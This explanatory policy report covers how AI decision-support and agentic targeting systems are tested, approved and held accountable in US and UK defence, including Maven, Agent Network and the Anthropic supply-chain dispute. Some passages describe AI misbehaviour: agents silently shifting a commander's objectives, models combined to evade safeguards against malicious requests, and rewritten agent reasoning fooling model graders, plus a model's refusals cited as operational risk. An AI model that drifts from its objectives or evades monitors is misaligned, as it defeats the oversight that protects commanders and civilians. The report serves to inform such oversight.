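Whether a duty holder is needed probably depends on what the staff does with the list. A map exercise with no live weapons would probably not need one. A live artillery exercise could, and the organization that supplies the software would then be "duty holder facing", the ministry's term for suppliers whose work affects a duty holder's ability to control risk. The term expressly includes IT service providers. These suppliers must give the duty holder evidence that their product is safe to use and report any failure to meet agreed safety criteria.

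### The AI directive

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), removes some of this doubt by naming command-and-control applications and decision-support tools as examples of what it covers. Even if no duty holder is responsible for the target list, somebody has to assess the ethical risks of using it, including physical harm and unreliability.

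The senior responsible owner, who answers for the program, must tell the organization's Responsible AI Senior Officer about any medium- or high-risk project. When developers hand a system over for operational use, the senior officer on the receiving side must "understand and accept the risk". Each use of AI also gets a risk rating that determines who approves it. The organization running the project can approve uses rated minor or moderate. Major risks go to department-wide oversight, such as the committee that approves investments. Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

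The rating covers residual risk, assuming all the controls are in place and "working as intended". That assumption is optimistic for decision support. If the control for towns is an officer who checks every top entry against a second source, a team could rate the risk moderate and keep the decision inside its own organization. A team that expected tired officers to skip the check might rate the same software's risk major and send the decision to the committee. Trial data on how often officers perform the check would be a better basis for the rating.

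Under JSP 936, teams must define where a system may operate, and they can limit its use by place, time or function, so "open country only" is an ordinary restriction. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This seems stricter than the duty-holding rules, although the directive also allows trade-offs between ethical risk and operational effectiveness.

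The ministry is still putting the directive into practice. The cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Each major organization in the ministry has now appointed its senior officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. A newer handbook sets out how development teams should pass concerns up to senior officers, but its legal and governance material was unfinished when Whittaker described the handbook in *AI and Defence*. The toolkit for assessing ethical risk was not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl. Outsiders therefore cannot check how a team chooses between "moderate" and "major".

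### The town defect in both systems

The table covers a case in which the American program rates the defect a serious risk and a British duty holder is in charge of the activity.

| | US Army | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it first | The testers and the program manager | The project team and its senior responsible owner |
| Who should tell the users | The portfolio executive, through the limits in the release | The project team and supplier, through the safety evidence and the list of known weaknesses |
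| Who can restrict use | Testers during a trial, the portfolio executive at release, and the commander on a mission | The official who approves the AI, the duty holder for the activity, and the operational commander |
| Who signs | The portfolio executive for the hazard and the release; the commander for the mission | The approver set by the AI risk rating; the receiving AI officer; the duty holder for the risk to life |

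The American warning may never reach the captain who runs the target list at 03:00 if a logistics officer files the release with the delivery papers. Printing "not approved for towns" in the manual would help a little, but it would be much better for the software to leave town entries unranked and display the reason.

In Britain, suppliers must report failures to meet agreed safety criteria. If the only criterion was an overall score of 85 percent, a supplier whose software scored 88 percent overall does not have to report that it scored only 28 out of 40 in towns. JSP 936 partly covers this gap by requiring that users receive the information they need to understand a model's risks, which should include known errors and weaknesses. But the project team can disclose the weakness in towns only if it has broken down the results by terrain.

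### Accepting a risk that nobody can inspect

Commanders already rely on many things they cannot inspect. A brigade commander, for example, accepts the risk of a helicopter flight on the word of people who have inspected the gearbox. JSP 936 applies similar reasoning to AI. It says that an individual output may be impossible to explain, but that testing can still show how well the system performs and how risky it is overall.

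The comparison with a gearbox is weaker than it seems because a bad ranking looks just like a good one, without the warning signs that a failing gearbox usually gives. A commander may never hear about the launcher that the software ranked fortieth. The failure rate also depends on the enemy, who will move more launchers into towns after learning that the software performs poorly there.

Even so, commanders do not need to see the model's parameters. Test results for the conditions in which a unit will fight are much more useful to them than an explanation of how the network works. A commander who knows the result for towns can restrict the software or demand a second source, and so can meaningfully accept the remaining risk. The 88 percent average alone does not allow this, because it does not show how the software performs in towns.

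Acceptance also means little if the commander cannot refuse. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a training case study produced with Dstl, describes a system that would free up several staff officers' posts and shrink the forward headquarters. Once those officers are gone, a commander who distrusts the software will struggle to return to ranking targets by hand, even if policy allows it.

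### Criteria, qualifications and blame

CSET wants commanders to settle more of this before a fight. They would decide when, where and in what context to use decision support, and prepare their forces to change the software's settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. Operators would learn the system's limits, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination suited to their role. For the target list, an examiner might show an operator 20 lists, some from towns and some from a frozen screen, and ask which ones the staff should not trust.

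CSET also recommends that units recertify regularly and share performance data with data scientists and testers. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer, who would record system flaws and user mistakes the way safety officers already report mishaps.

These measures would improve safety, but they would also make it easier to blame users. Suppose a commander bans the ranking in towns, and a captain uses it in a hamlet of 12 houses because nobody has defined "town". If the strike goes wrong, investigators will find a written rule and a certificate showing that the captain had trained on it. They may pay less attention to the developer who could have hidden the ranking near buildings, or to the integrator who left the system dependent on one camera.

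The US Army may make a similar shift. Mutuel expects the commands that receive AI systems to become responsible for monitoring them. Units see how the software behaves in real use, but they usually learn what was at a location only if they fired at it or sent someone to look. They therefore cannot easily measure how many good targets the software ranked too low.

The Dstl case study tries to divide responsibility more evenly. It makes developers responsible for the system's accuracy and the military organization responsible for training and guidelines, but commanders "must remain ultimately accountable for their actions". JSP 936 is more useful on this point. It states that neither the operator nor the duty holder is solely responsible for an AI system's behavior, and it requires the governance chain to identify who is responsible for each contributing factor, such as the training data.

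CSET's recommendations are still worth adopting, because commanders will get the blame for bad strikes with or without them. Written criteria at least give a colonel grounds to refuse an unsuitable tool, and a record of incidents can show that different operators keep running into the same fault. But training, which MIL-STD-882E already ranks among the weakest mitigations, should not replace an affordable repair.

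A commander's signature should also cover only the risks disclosed to the commander. If the program office knew how the system performed in towns but sent the division only its average performance, the commander has not accepted the risk in towns, and the program office should still answer for it.

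## Fielding when tests are shortened or waived

A commander can judge the risk of using the target list in towns only if someone has tested it there. If the department skips that test to field the software a month sooner, nobody learns that the top entry is wrong in, say, 12 of 40 runs, and every official who signs afterward does so without knowing the error rate. Whether the department may skip a test depends mainly on whether the requirement comes from Congress or only from the department's own rules.

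### What the law requires

Congress set the core rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. A major weapon system cannot move beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until its operational testing is complete. Simulation or document review alone is not enough. For the largest programs, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan in writing, and Congress must receive the Director's report before the department makes its final decision on full production.

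These rules suit missiles better than software that produces target lists, because software has no low-rate production and a tool that only advises a commander is not obviously a weapon system. Most of the testing rules that matter for decision support therefore come from the department. The last column of this table is a plain reading of the texts, and a lawyer could contest some of it.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Can the department waive it? |
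|---|---|---|
| Finish operational testing before full production of a major weapon system | Statute | No |
| Get the Director's written approval of the test plan for one of the largest programs | Statute | No |
| Run an initial operational test before fully deploying software | Department instruction | Yes, unless the program also falls under the statute |
| Test AI on data withheld from its developers | Department manual | Yes |
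| Have a named official accept each safety risk | Department instruction and standard | Apparently yes |

Even the statute allows the department to put one of its largest programs into operational use before the final production decision. The Director must then report on the test results "as soon as practicable" afterward, so troops could be fighting with the system before Congress reads those results.

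The statute also contains a good model for waivers. It normally bars the Director from hiring advisers who helped develop or test the system under evaluation. The Director can waive this rule, but only by stating in writing that the adviser will be impartial, and the department's Inspector General must review every waiver. Anyone who later doubts the decision can find out who made it and why.

### The January 2026 strategy

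The AI strategy that Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with authorizations to operate, contracting and hiring (Department of War, 2026). It created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" in a speech at SpaceX and said it could take problems to the deputy secretary, according to *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

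The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering runs the board and also oversees developmental testing and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which has orders to speed up deployment. One person is therefore responsible for the test, for the schedule it delays, and for deciding whether to waive it.

The strategy also directs CDAO to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the department can deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. This is a supply-chain goal and a main criterion for choosing vendors. It does not order any unit to use an untested model, but it also does not set a minimum amount of testing or distinguish between a chatbot that drafts leave requests and an assistant that ranks targets.

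Thirty days is enough time for some useful testing. A staff that ran 20-minute trials for four 40-hour weeks would complete 480. If none ended in a wrong approval, and the trials were independent, the true rate of wrong approvals would probably be below about 0.6 percent. But engineers first have to connect the new model to the network and check its security. If that takes three of the four weeks, the staff has time for only 120 trials, and that upper limit rises to 2.5 percent.

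The strategy does not name anyone who is responsible for the risk when the board waives a test. Each of its seven "pace-setting projects", which include the Agent Network for battle management, has a single accountable leader. But the leaders' monthly reports focus on how quickly they deploy and update their systems, and the strategy does not require them to report which tests they skipped.

Without a new rule, the officials who normally accept safety risks presumably still have to sign for them, including the risk a program must record under MIL-STD-882E when it skips required software work. But the standard is department policy, so the board could apparently waive the signature along with the test. The board's waivers do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever waived a signature this way.

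### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, asks agencies to give their staff the most advanced AI models "without delay" and also to make sure that AI is reliable and controllable. The memorandum contains no one-month deadline for deployment, although War on the Rocks attributes such a mandate to it. The 30-day goal comes from the January strategy.

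The memorandum calls for "rigorous" testing measures but does not assign them to an office. It gave the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence until October 3 to send White House officials standard methods for testing AI. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The methods and the range would help with the lack of ways to test language models, but neither would settle who runs the tests.

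The section on accountability comes closest to naming a risk owner. It holds commanders and heads of agencies responsible "at every level of command", but the obligations it refers to concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It does not say who accepts the risk of hitting the wrong house when a colonel relies on an untested target list in a town.

The memorandum is much more precise about vendors. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, and must personally report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. This rule could be adapted to waived tests with little change, requiring a named senior official, an end date and a report to someone outside the program.

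### The 2026 defense authorization act

Congress took a slower approach in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a team led by the head of CDAO to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, test procedures, documentation and how long an assessment stays valid. It must also match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use, which the 30-day goal does not do.

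The department had to set up the team by June 1, 2026. The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework, and the department must assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The section does not prohibit the department from using a system before then. If a headquarters started using a planning assistant in January 2026 and its vendor replaced the model every three months, the assistant could run on eight different models before the first required assessment.

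The definition of a "major" system also leaves gaps. Among other conditions, a system must have at least 500 users a year. The definition could therefore cover a personnel database with 600 users but would exclude a targeting tool with 300, even if the tool's mistakes could kill people. The list of required team members includes technology and acquisition officials but not the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whom the Secretary would have to add.

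Section 1533 doesn't specify who accepts the risk if an assessment is late or bad. The board cannot waive the assessment, because it is required by statute. But the department writes the framework, so it can decide how demanding the assessment is.

Other parts of the act deal more with attacks on AI than with bad advice from it. For example, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a security policy for the department's AI. Congress has paid closer attention to autonomous weapons. According to Lawfare, section 1061 gives Congress more insight into how the department uses them, including its legal analysis. An AI-generated target list that leaves the choice to a human would not normally get this scrutiny.

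### How Maven spread

The Maven Smart System is a widely used command system, but the public knows little about its testing. It came out of Project Maven, which the department launched in 2017. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), it brings sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface where users can identify targets, weigh options and follow the results. The Joint Staff and the combatant commands, which run American operations around the world, use it.

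In September 2026, CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, said the department was finding uses for Maven in logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting, and that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The headline of Defense One's report, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), fairly summarizes the ambition.

Using Maven as a single system spares officers from copying data between screens, a step that causes errors. But each new use needs its own evidence that the software works. Software that spots launchers well in drone footage may still miscount missiles in a warehouse. Replacing older systems also removes a basis for comparison and a backup for when Maven fails.

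### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

Official statements give little detail about the use of AI in the 2026 campaign. The US military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). In an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), three appeals judges wrote that in 2024 the Department of War began using Claude in connection with various military operations. The quoted passage does not mention Iran or targeting.

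The claim that Central Command used Claude through Maven to produce roughly 1,000 targets in a day comes from a commentary in War on the Rocks, not from an official statement. The commentary also cites Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Even taken together, these statements don't support the conclusion that Claude chose the targets for thousands of strikes. A target on a list may never be attacked, and a strike may hit a target that analysts found months earlier without AI. To connect a particular strike to the software, an investigator would need the entry as it appeared on the screen, the evidence behind it, and a record of what the officer checked before approving it. No public account provides these for any strike in the campaign.

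The public also knows very little about how well Maven works. The last published accuracy figures date from 2024, and War on the Rocks argues that nobody outside the program can say whether the gap with human analysts has since closed. Classified tests may exist, so the lack of published results doesn't mean the system is untested.

The commentary also cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. These results are a reason to test a language model carefully before a staff relies on it, but they aren't an estimate of Maven's error rate. Maven can supply a model with current reports, which might improve its answers or introduce new errors.

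Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour with Maven, according to War on the Rocks. If 50 officers shared the work equally, each would have only three minutes per decision, so trials would need to run at that pace.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of those uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Negotiations failed, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allowed the department to exclude its products. The January strategy had already called for models without usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications.

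The dispute matters for testing because a developer usually knows its model better than any later tester does. If an artillery maker warns that a gun's barrel will burst above a certain charge, no sensible army ignores it. A developer that considers its model too unreliable to select targets without a human is giving a similar warning.

Tests can help settle whether a model is reliable enough, but some restrictions are about values. A ban on mass surveillance could apply even to a model that does the job perfectly, because the objection is to the surveillance itself, and tests cannot settle whether a government should watch its citizens. A ban on fully autonomous weapons can rest on concerns about reliability, values, or both.

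The case for government control begins with accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. The Department of War told the court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate the company's terms of use.

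The case for developer limits is that someone must be able to refuse before the sale. According to MeriTalk, seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation. They also warned that the government could lose access to advanced models because of the ruling. If companies learn that admitting limits can hurt their business, they may tell testers about fewer of them.

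Each side could accept more of the other's position than the dispute suggests. NSPM-11 bars companies from having the ability to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer can accept that and still refuse, in advance, to sell its model for a particular use. The government can decide how to use what it buys and still require the developer to disclose known weaknesses. The hard case is when the model is already part of the system and the government considers a use necessary but the developer considers it unsafe.

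Testers can also measure refusals. They could give the model 300 realistic requests from a headquarters, including some about strikes, and count how many it refuses. If it refused none, the true refusal rate for such requests would probably be below 1 percent. This would show whether the feared refusal was likely in the model the department had, but it would not protect the department from a later contract dispute or a new version that behaves differently.

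### Where the case stands

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had used two different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim." Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found the designation was invalid under the first law and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.

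On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority held that this law does not require the supplier to have a hostile motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), it also accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company cannot access the model after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited.

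The department can therefore still exclude Anthropic from its contracts, although the California injunction blocks the broader designation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

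The two courts decided whether the Secretary could exclude Anthropic under particular laws, and did not have to decide who should set the limits on a military model. Even if Anthropic wins, the department will still have to decide how to handle a developer's warning.

The department's conditions for exceptions to its phaseout of Anthropic's tools were stricter than the board's published rules. Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026) reports that a March 6 memo from the department's chief information officer allowed units to ask to keep using the tools after the six-month phaseout. A unit had to show that the work was critical and that no alternative existed, and submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk. The January strategy sets no such conditions for skipping a test.

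### What delay costs

The January strategy argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This argument deserves serious attention, because troops keep using their current systems while a new one is tested. If a staff is too slow to find an enemy launcher, the launcher may kill a platoon. Models also improve quickly, so a program that spends a year testing a model may field it after a better one is available.

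Suppose, as a made-up example, that a new target list would save two lives a week and a full test would take 10 weeks. Waiting for the test would mean losing 20 lives. But there is a 20 percent chance that the software has a hidden fault that would kill five people a week, and the test would certainly find it.

If units in the field would notice the fault after four weeks, fielding at once would lead to four expected deaths from the fault, far fewer than the 20 from waiting. If they would take a year to notice, the expected deaths from the fault rise to 52, and testing first is much better. The two choices lead to the same number of expected deaths if units would take 20 weeks to notice.

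Much depends on how quickly a force notices its own mistakes. The strategy relies on field experiments, with feedback "within days not years". That works well for software that crashes or shows an empty map, because soldiers complain at once, but badly for a wrong target, because a unit may never learn who was in the building. The case for fielding quickly is therefore strongest for tools whose errors are obvious and easy to reverse, such as software that drafts a supply request, and weakest for target lists.

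### Misused or ignored

War on the Rocks counters that skipping tests can defeat its own purpose. Fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage automation bias. If a model then fails in ways that nobody warned them about, officers stop trusting it and work around it, and a headquarters that has gone back to paper maps gains nothing from getting the software early.

The second half of this reply is less certain than the first. Maven has spread to more and more users with little published testing, which is some evidence that officers sometimes use systems whose test results they haven't seen. They may know of classified results, judge the tool by daily experience, or have little choice once it replaces the older systems. None of this shows that they check its output well.

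The commentary also expresses doubt that the department could test every new model even if it wanted to. The office responsible for AI assurance began building clearer test processes in the spring of 2026 but then lost staff, and the Director's office is still much smaller than before the 2025 cuts. These staff shortages are a good argument for hiring testers. They also give some support to the board's position, because requiring a test nobody can run causes delay without producing data.

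### What evidence would decide

The department has ordered CDAO to measure how often people use each AI system and how much it helps their mission. High usage alone doesn't show that a system helps, since an officer who accepts every recommendation without reading it would also count as a frequent user.

The department could learn much more by varying the timing. It could give a new model to six headquarters after 30 days of testing and to six similar ones after 120 days, with the groups assigned by lot. Evaluators would plant the same errors in both groups' exercises and record how many errors each group caught, how many valid targets it missed, and how often its staff worked around the tool. If the early group found more targets and made no more mistakes, the case for fielding early would be much stronger. With only 12 headquarters, though, the comparison could reveal only large differences.

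A cheaper method would be for the department to pick, say, 20 waivers at random and run the missing tests while units are already using the system. If none of the 20 tests found a serious fault, the share of all waived tests that would have found one would probably be below about 14 percent. If five did, the board would have good reason to waive fewer tests, and the affected units would need a warning straight away.

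Both methods need a list of every waiver and a way to collect errors from the field. The House Armed Services Committee's summary of House proposals for the next defense act includes an AI incident reporting program and a framework for deploying models rapidly. Incident reports would still miss most wrong targets that nobody noticed, so evaluators would also have to review a random sample of approved strikes and check what was actually there.

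## Systems that change after approval

A system that passes every test can later perform differently than it did in testing. Suppose a target-ranking assistant finishes its trials in June, and officials accept its remaining risk that month. By December it may be running a different model, using different data sources and operating in snow, while the approval documents still describe the June version.

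### How test results go out of date

Some changes are deliberate, such as when a vendor replaces the language model or developers retrain the detector on new images. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert note in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the US Navy updated its Aegis combat software at sea in 2024, and they warn that updates can introduce new bugs. If a new version corrects 40 of the old version's mistakes and makes 30 new ones, its average score improves, but officers who had learned the old version's weaknesses now face 30 errors they don't expect.

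A new data feed can have the same effect without any change to the model. For example, an allied radar might send its reports ten minutes late, and the fusion software might treat them as current.

An approved system can also perform worse because conditions change. A detector trained on summer images will encounter snow, and the enemy will adapt. Engineers call this loss of performance "drift."

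Agentic AI can also change through what it remembers and which tools it chooses. An agent that concludes on Monday that launchers hide near farms may still rank farms too high on Thursday. It may also use a weather service or another agent that testers never connected to it. The software's version number stays the same in both cases, so nobody has an obvious reason to test it again.

### What the DoD manual requires

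The DoD manual on operational testing of AI requires each program to have a monitoring plan to spot changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. Test plans must also list the measures that testers will need to recheck as sensors, data feeds and threats change. The program manager sets the criteria for retesting after fielding. Test organizations must help detect data drift in time. They must also support automatic alerts and the ability to switch the system off, return it to an earlier version or put it in a safer mode.

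A program can detect some drift without having the right answers. If 40 percent of this week's images show snow and none of the test images did, the test results probably no longer apply, even if nobody has found a mistake.

Measuring errors takes more work. Suppose 5 percent of the list's entries were wrong in trials, and the staff now checks 100 entries a day against a second source. If the program orders a retest whenever a day's check finds 10 or more errors, chance alone will trigger a retest of an unchanged system about once every five weeks. If the error rate doubles, the check will catch it in about two days on average. Lowering the trigger to 8 errors would catch the change sooner but cause a false alarm about every eight days.

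The manual leaves such thresholds to the program. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how well other guidance fills this gap. They took two imaginary programs, an AI targeting aid and a conventional flight planner, through the planning phase of the department's software acquisition process. They found the guidance weak or absent on when to retrain a model and how to manage drift. Their list of governing documents omits the DoD manual, which requires a program to have triggers, so the guidance is somewhat better than their results suggest. But two program offices could still set very different triggers for the same software.

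Returning to an earlier version is also harder for an agent with memory. Reinstalling last month's software does not erase what the agent has stored since then. Engineers would also have to restore a saved copy of the memory, and would lose anything the agent had correctly learned since that copy was made. The manual, which excludes generative AI, gives no procedure for this.

### What 240 test practices take for granted

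Richard and colleagues studied why these problems are worse for agentic AI. They screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices, such as test methods, metrics and required procedures. They worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test, and held about a dozen interviews with people in military testing, defense buying, AI evaluation and policy. From this work they identified eight assumptions, in four groups they call specifiability, stability, composability and supervisability.

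Specifiability means that testers can describe the system's behavior, inputs and connections well enough for a sample of cases to represent the rest. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would class both as unit reassignments and might test only the harmless one. Agents also choose their own inputs. If testers jam a radar and the agent responds by consulting different sources, the testers can't easily tell whether the jamming or the new sources caused a bad result.

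A system is stable if repeated trials sample the same process, results remain valid until someone declares a change, and the system keeps the same objective. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a naval picture across changes of watch. It passes on its own inferences and actual observations without marking which is which, so the incoming officer cannot tell how far to trust the picture. An agent's objectives can also change unnoticed. It may reorder a commander's priorities because of new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the new list would look the same in either case.

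A system is composable if tests of its parts are a reliable guide to how the whole will behave. Separate agents might produce a feasible supply plan, a sound strike option and a sensible intelligence plan, but each agent might assume that friendly forces are in a different place. The conflict would appear only when another agent combined the three. In an experiment that the paper cites, two models each complied with fewer than 3 percent of malicious requests when used alone, but an attacker who used them together got unsafe output 43 percent of the time. The experiment tested a deliberate attack on general-purpose models, so it doesn't estimate the failure rate in a headquarters, but it shows that two components that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

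Supervisability means an operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it. Agents can produce recommendations faster than officers can check them. The approval rate is a poor sign of whether officers are keeping up, because it rises both when the recommendations improve and when officers stop reading them. Richard and colleagues advise recording which recommendations operators reject and why.

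These problems mainly affect the argument in an assurance case. Suppose the claim is that the assistant never presents an old inference as a new sighting, and the evidence is 100 trials in which it did not. The argument assumes that the fielded assistant behaves like the one in the trials. After the assistant has stored three months of memory, the trial results are still accurate, but they are a much weaker guide to how it will behave.

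### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence cannot support a broad claim that an agentic system is safe or reliable. They think developers could still support narrower claims if the necessary test methods mature.

One such claim limits the system to a stated role and set of conditions, such as "this agent drafts supply plans for one division and has no access to target data". Makers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for. Conditions in war are harder to specify, partly because an enemy will deliberately create ones outside the limits.

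Another claim concerns how the agent reached its answer. It might put the right launcher at the top of the list after ignoring the newest report, and a test that graded only the final list would pass it. Testers can instead examine the record of each source and tool the agent used. Language models can help grade these records but are easy to mislead. In work the paper cites, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues therefore consider model graders better suited to finding cases for humans to examine than to certifying a system.

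Developers can also claim that certain actions are impossible without permission. For example, a separate program could block any message without the commander's authorization code from reaching an artillery battery. Testers can check this program thoroughly without predicting everything the agent might try, although it won't stop a commander from authorizing a bad strike.

A further claim concerns how much results vary between runs. Testers give the agent the same task many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record the spread of results. Without this baseline, they cannot tell a real change from ordinary variation. The paper cites an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

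Once the system is in use, the claims must also cover corrections. If headquarters withdraws a false report about the farm, the main agent may delete it while a planning agent keeps a summary that still puts a launcher there. Testers can plant a false report, withdraw it, and measure how long it takes for all copies of it, and all conclusions drawn from it, to disappear. To detect slower changes, they can keep a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly give it the same inputs as the fielded one. If their outputs begin to differ, stored memory is a likely cause.

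Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without running trials. Many of the remedies come from preprints and are untested in command and control. They assessed remedies for specifiability, stability and composability but not for supervisability, which requires research on human operators. They used only public documents, and classified programs may already have solved some of these problems. Their reasoning about memory is very convincing, because what an agent has stored can change while its version number stays the same. They do not establish how often such changes lead to bad decisions.

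### Twenty steps at 99 percent

Long tasks need more reliable steps than short ones. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to turn a sighting into a plan, and each step has a 99 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is:

0.99^20 = 0.82

About 18 percent of plans will therefore contain at least one error. To get 99 percent of plans entirely right, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95 percent of the time.

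Checking can greatly increase the share of plans that are correct. If a checker catches 90 percent of errors and the agent then redoes those steps correctly, only 1 step in 1,000 stays wrong, and 98 percent of plans are correct. If the checker catches only half of the errors, 90 percent of plans are correct. Checking also takes time, and a checker that wrongly rejects 5 percent of good steps will cause about one false alarm per plan.

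An agent can recover from an error only if it can undo the step. It can recalculate a route, for example, but not recall a message that an allied headquarters has already acted on. The checks should therefore come before irreversible steps.

The calculation changes when errors occur together. Suppose the agent loads the wrong map in 1 run out of 100, which ruins all 20 steps, and makes no other errors. Each step is still right 99 percent of the time, but 99 percent of plans are entirely right, compared with 82 percent when errors are independent. The failures are rarer but much worse. A checker that uses the same map will miss them, and if a dozen headquarters share that map, they may all get bad plans at the same time.

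Shared errors also make checking less useful. In the earlier example, the checker caught 90 percent of independent errors. If half of the agent's errors come from a source the checker also relies on, and the checker misses all of those, it will catch only 45 percent of all errors, and the share of correct plans will fall from 98 to about 90 percent. A second copy of the same model is therefore a weaker check than a different kind of sensor or an officer who uses a different source.

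The 99 percent figure may not hold throughout the task either, because each step builds on earlier output. If reliability is 99 percent for the first 10 steps and 97 percent for the last 10, only 67 percent of plans will have no errors. Testers should measure complete tasks of realistic length instead of multiplying scores from single steps, but sample-size limits apply to those trials too.

### Agent Network

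These questions already matter for Agent Network, which the Department of War announced on June 25, 2026. The press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that work continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The project builds on work by Palantir and by Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating AI agents.

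The first uses of the DOD's agent network will involve military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Officials want units to draw agents from this common network instead of building their own.

The release states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's website describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Both descriptions can be true, since agents could support every stage while a human makes each decision. But agents that choose which sources to search and which options to show strongly influence those decisions. Defense One's *Agentic-AI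 tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The release does not name a test organization, give any pass criteria or say whether the results will be public. No test plan or results for Agent Network appear to have been published since, though classified tests may be under way. Richard and colleagues use the project as their opening example but have no data on how it performs.

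Keeping tests of a common network up to date could be especially hard. If the network has 10 agents and developers update each one once a month, the combination changes about every three days, so a two-week trial would be out of date before it ended. The department could make its promise much easier to judge, without revealing any targets, by publishing which office tests the whole network, who may add an agent, how long agents keep their memory, and what change would trigger a new test.

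### Approvals that expire

An authority to operate on a network often has an end date, but an acceptance of safety risk usually relies on someone noticing that the system has changed and the evidence no longer applies. Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions in advance under which an approval expires, and naming who owns the remaining uncertainty.

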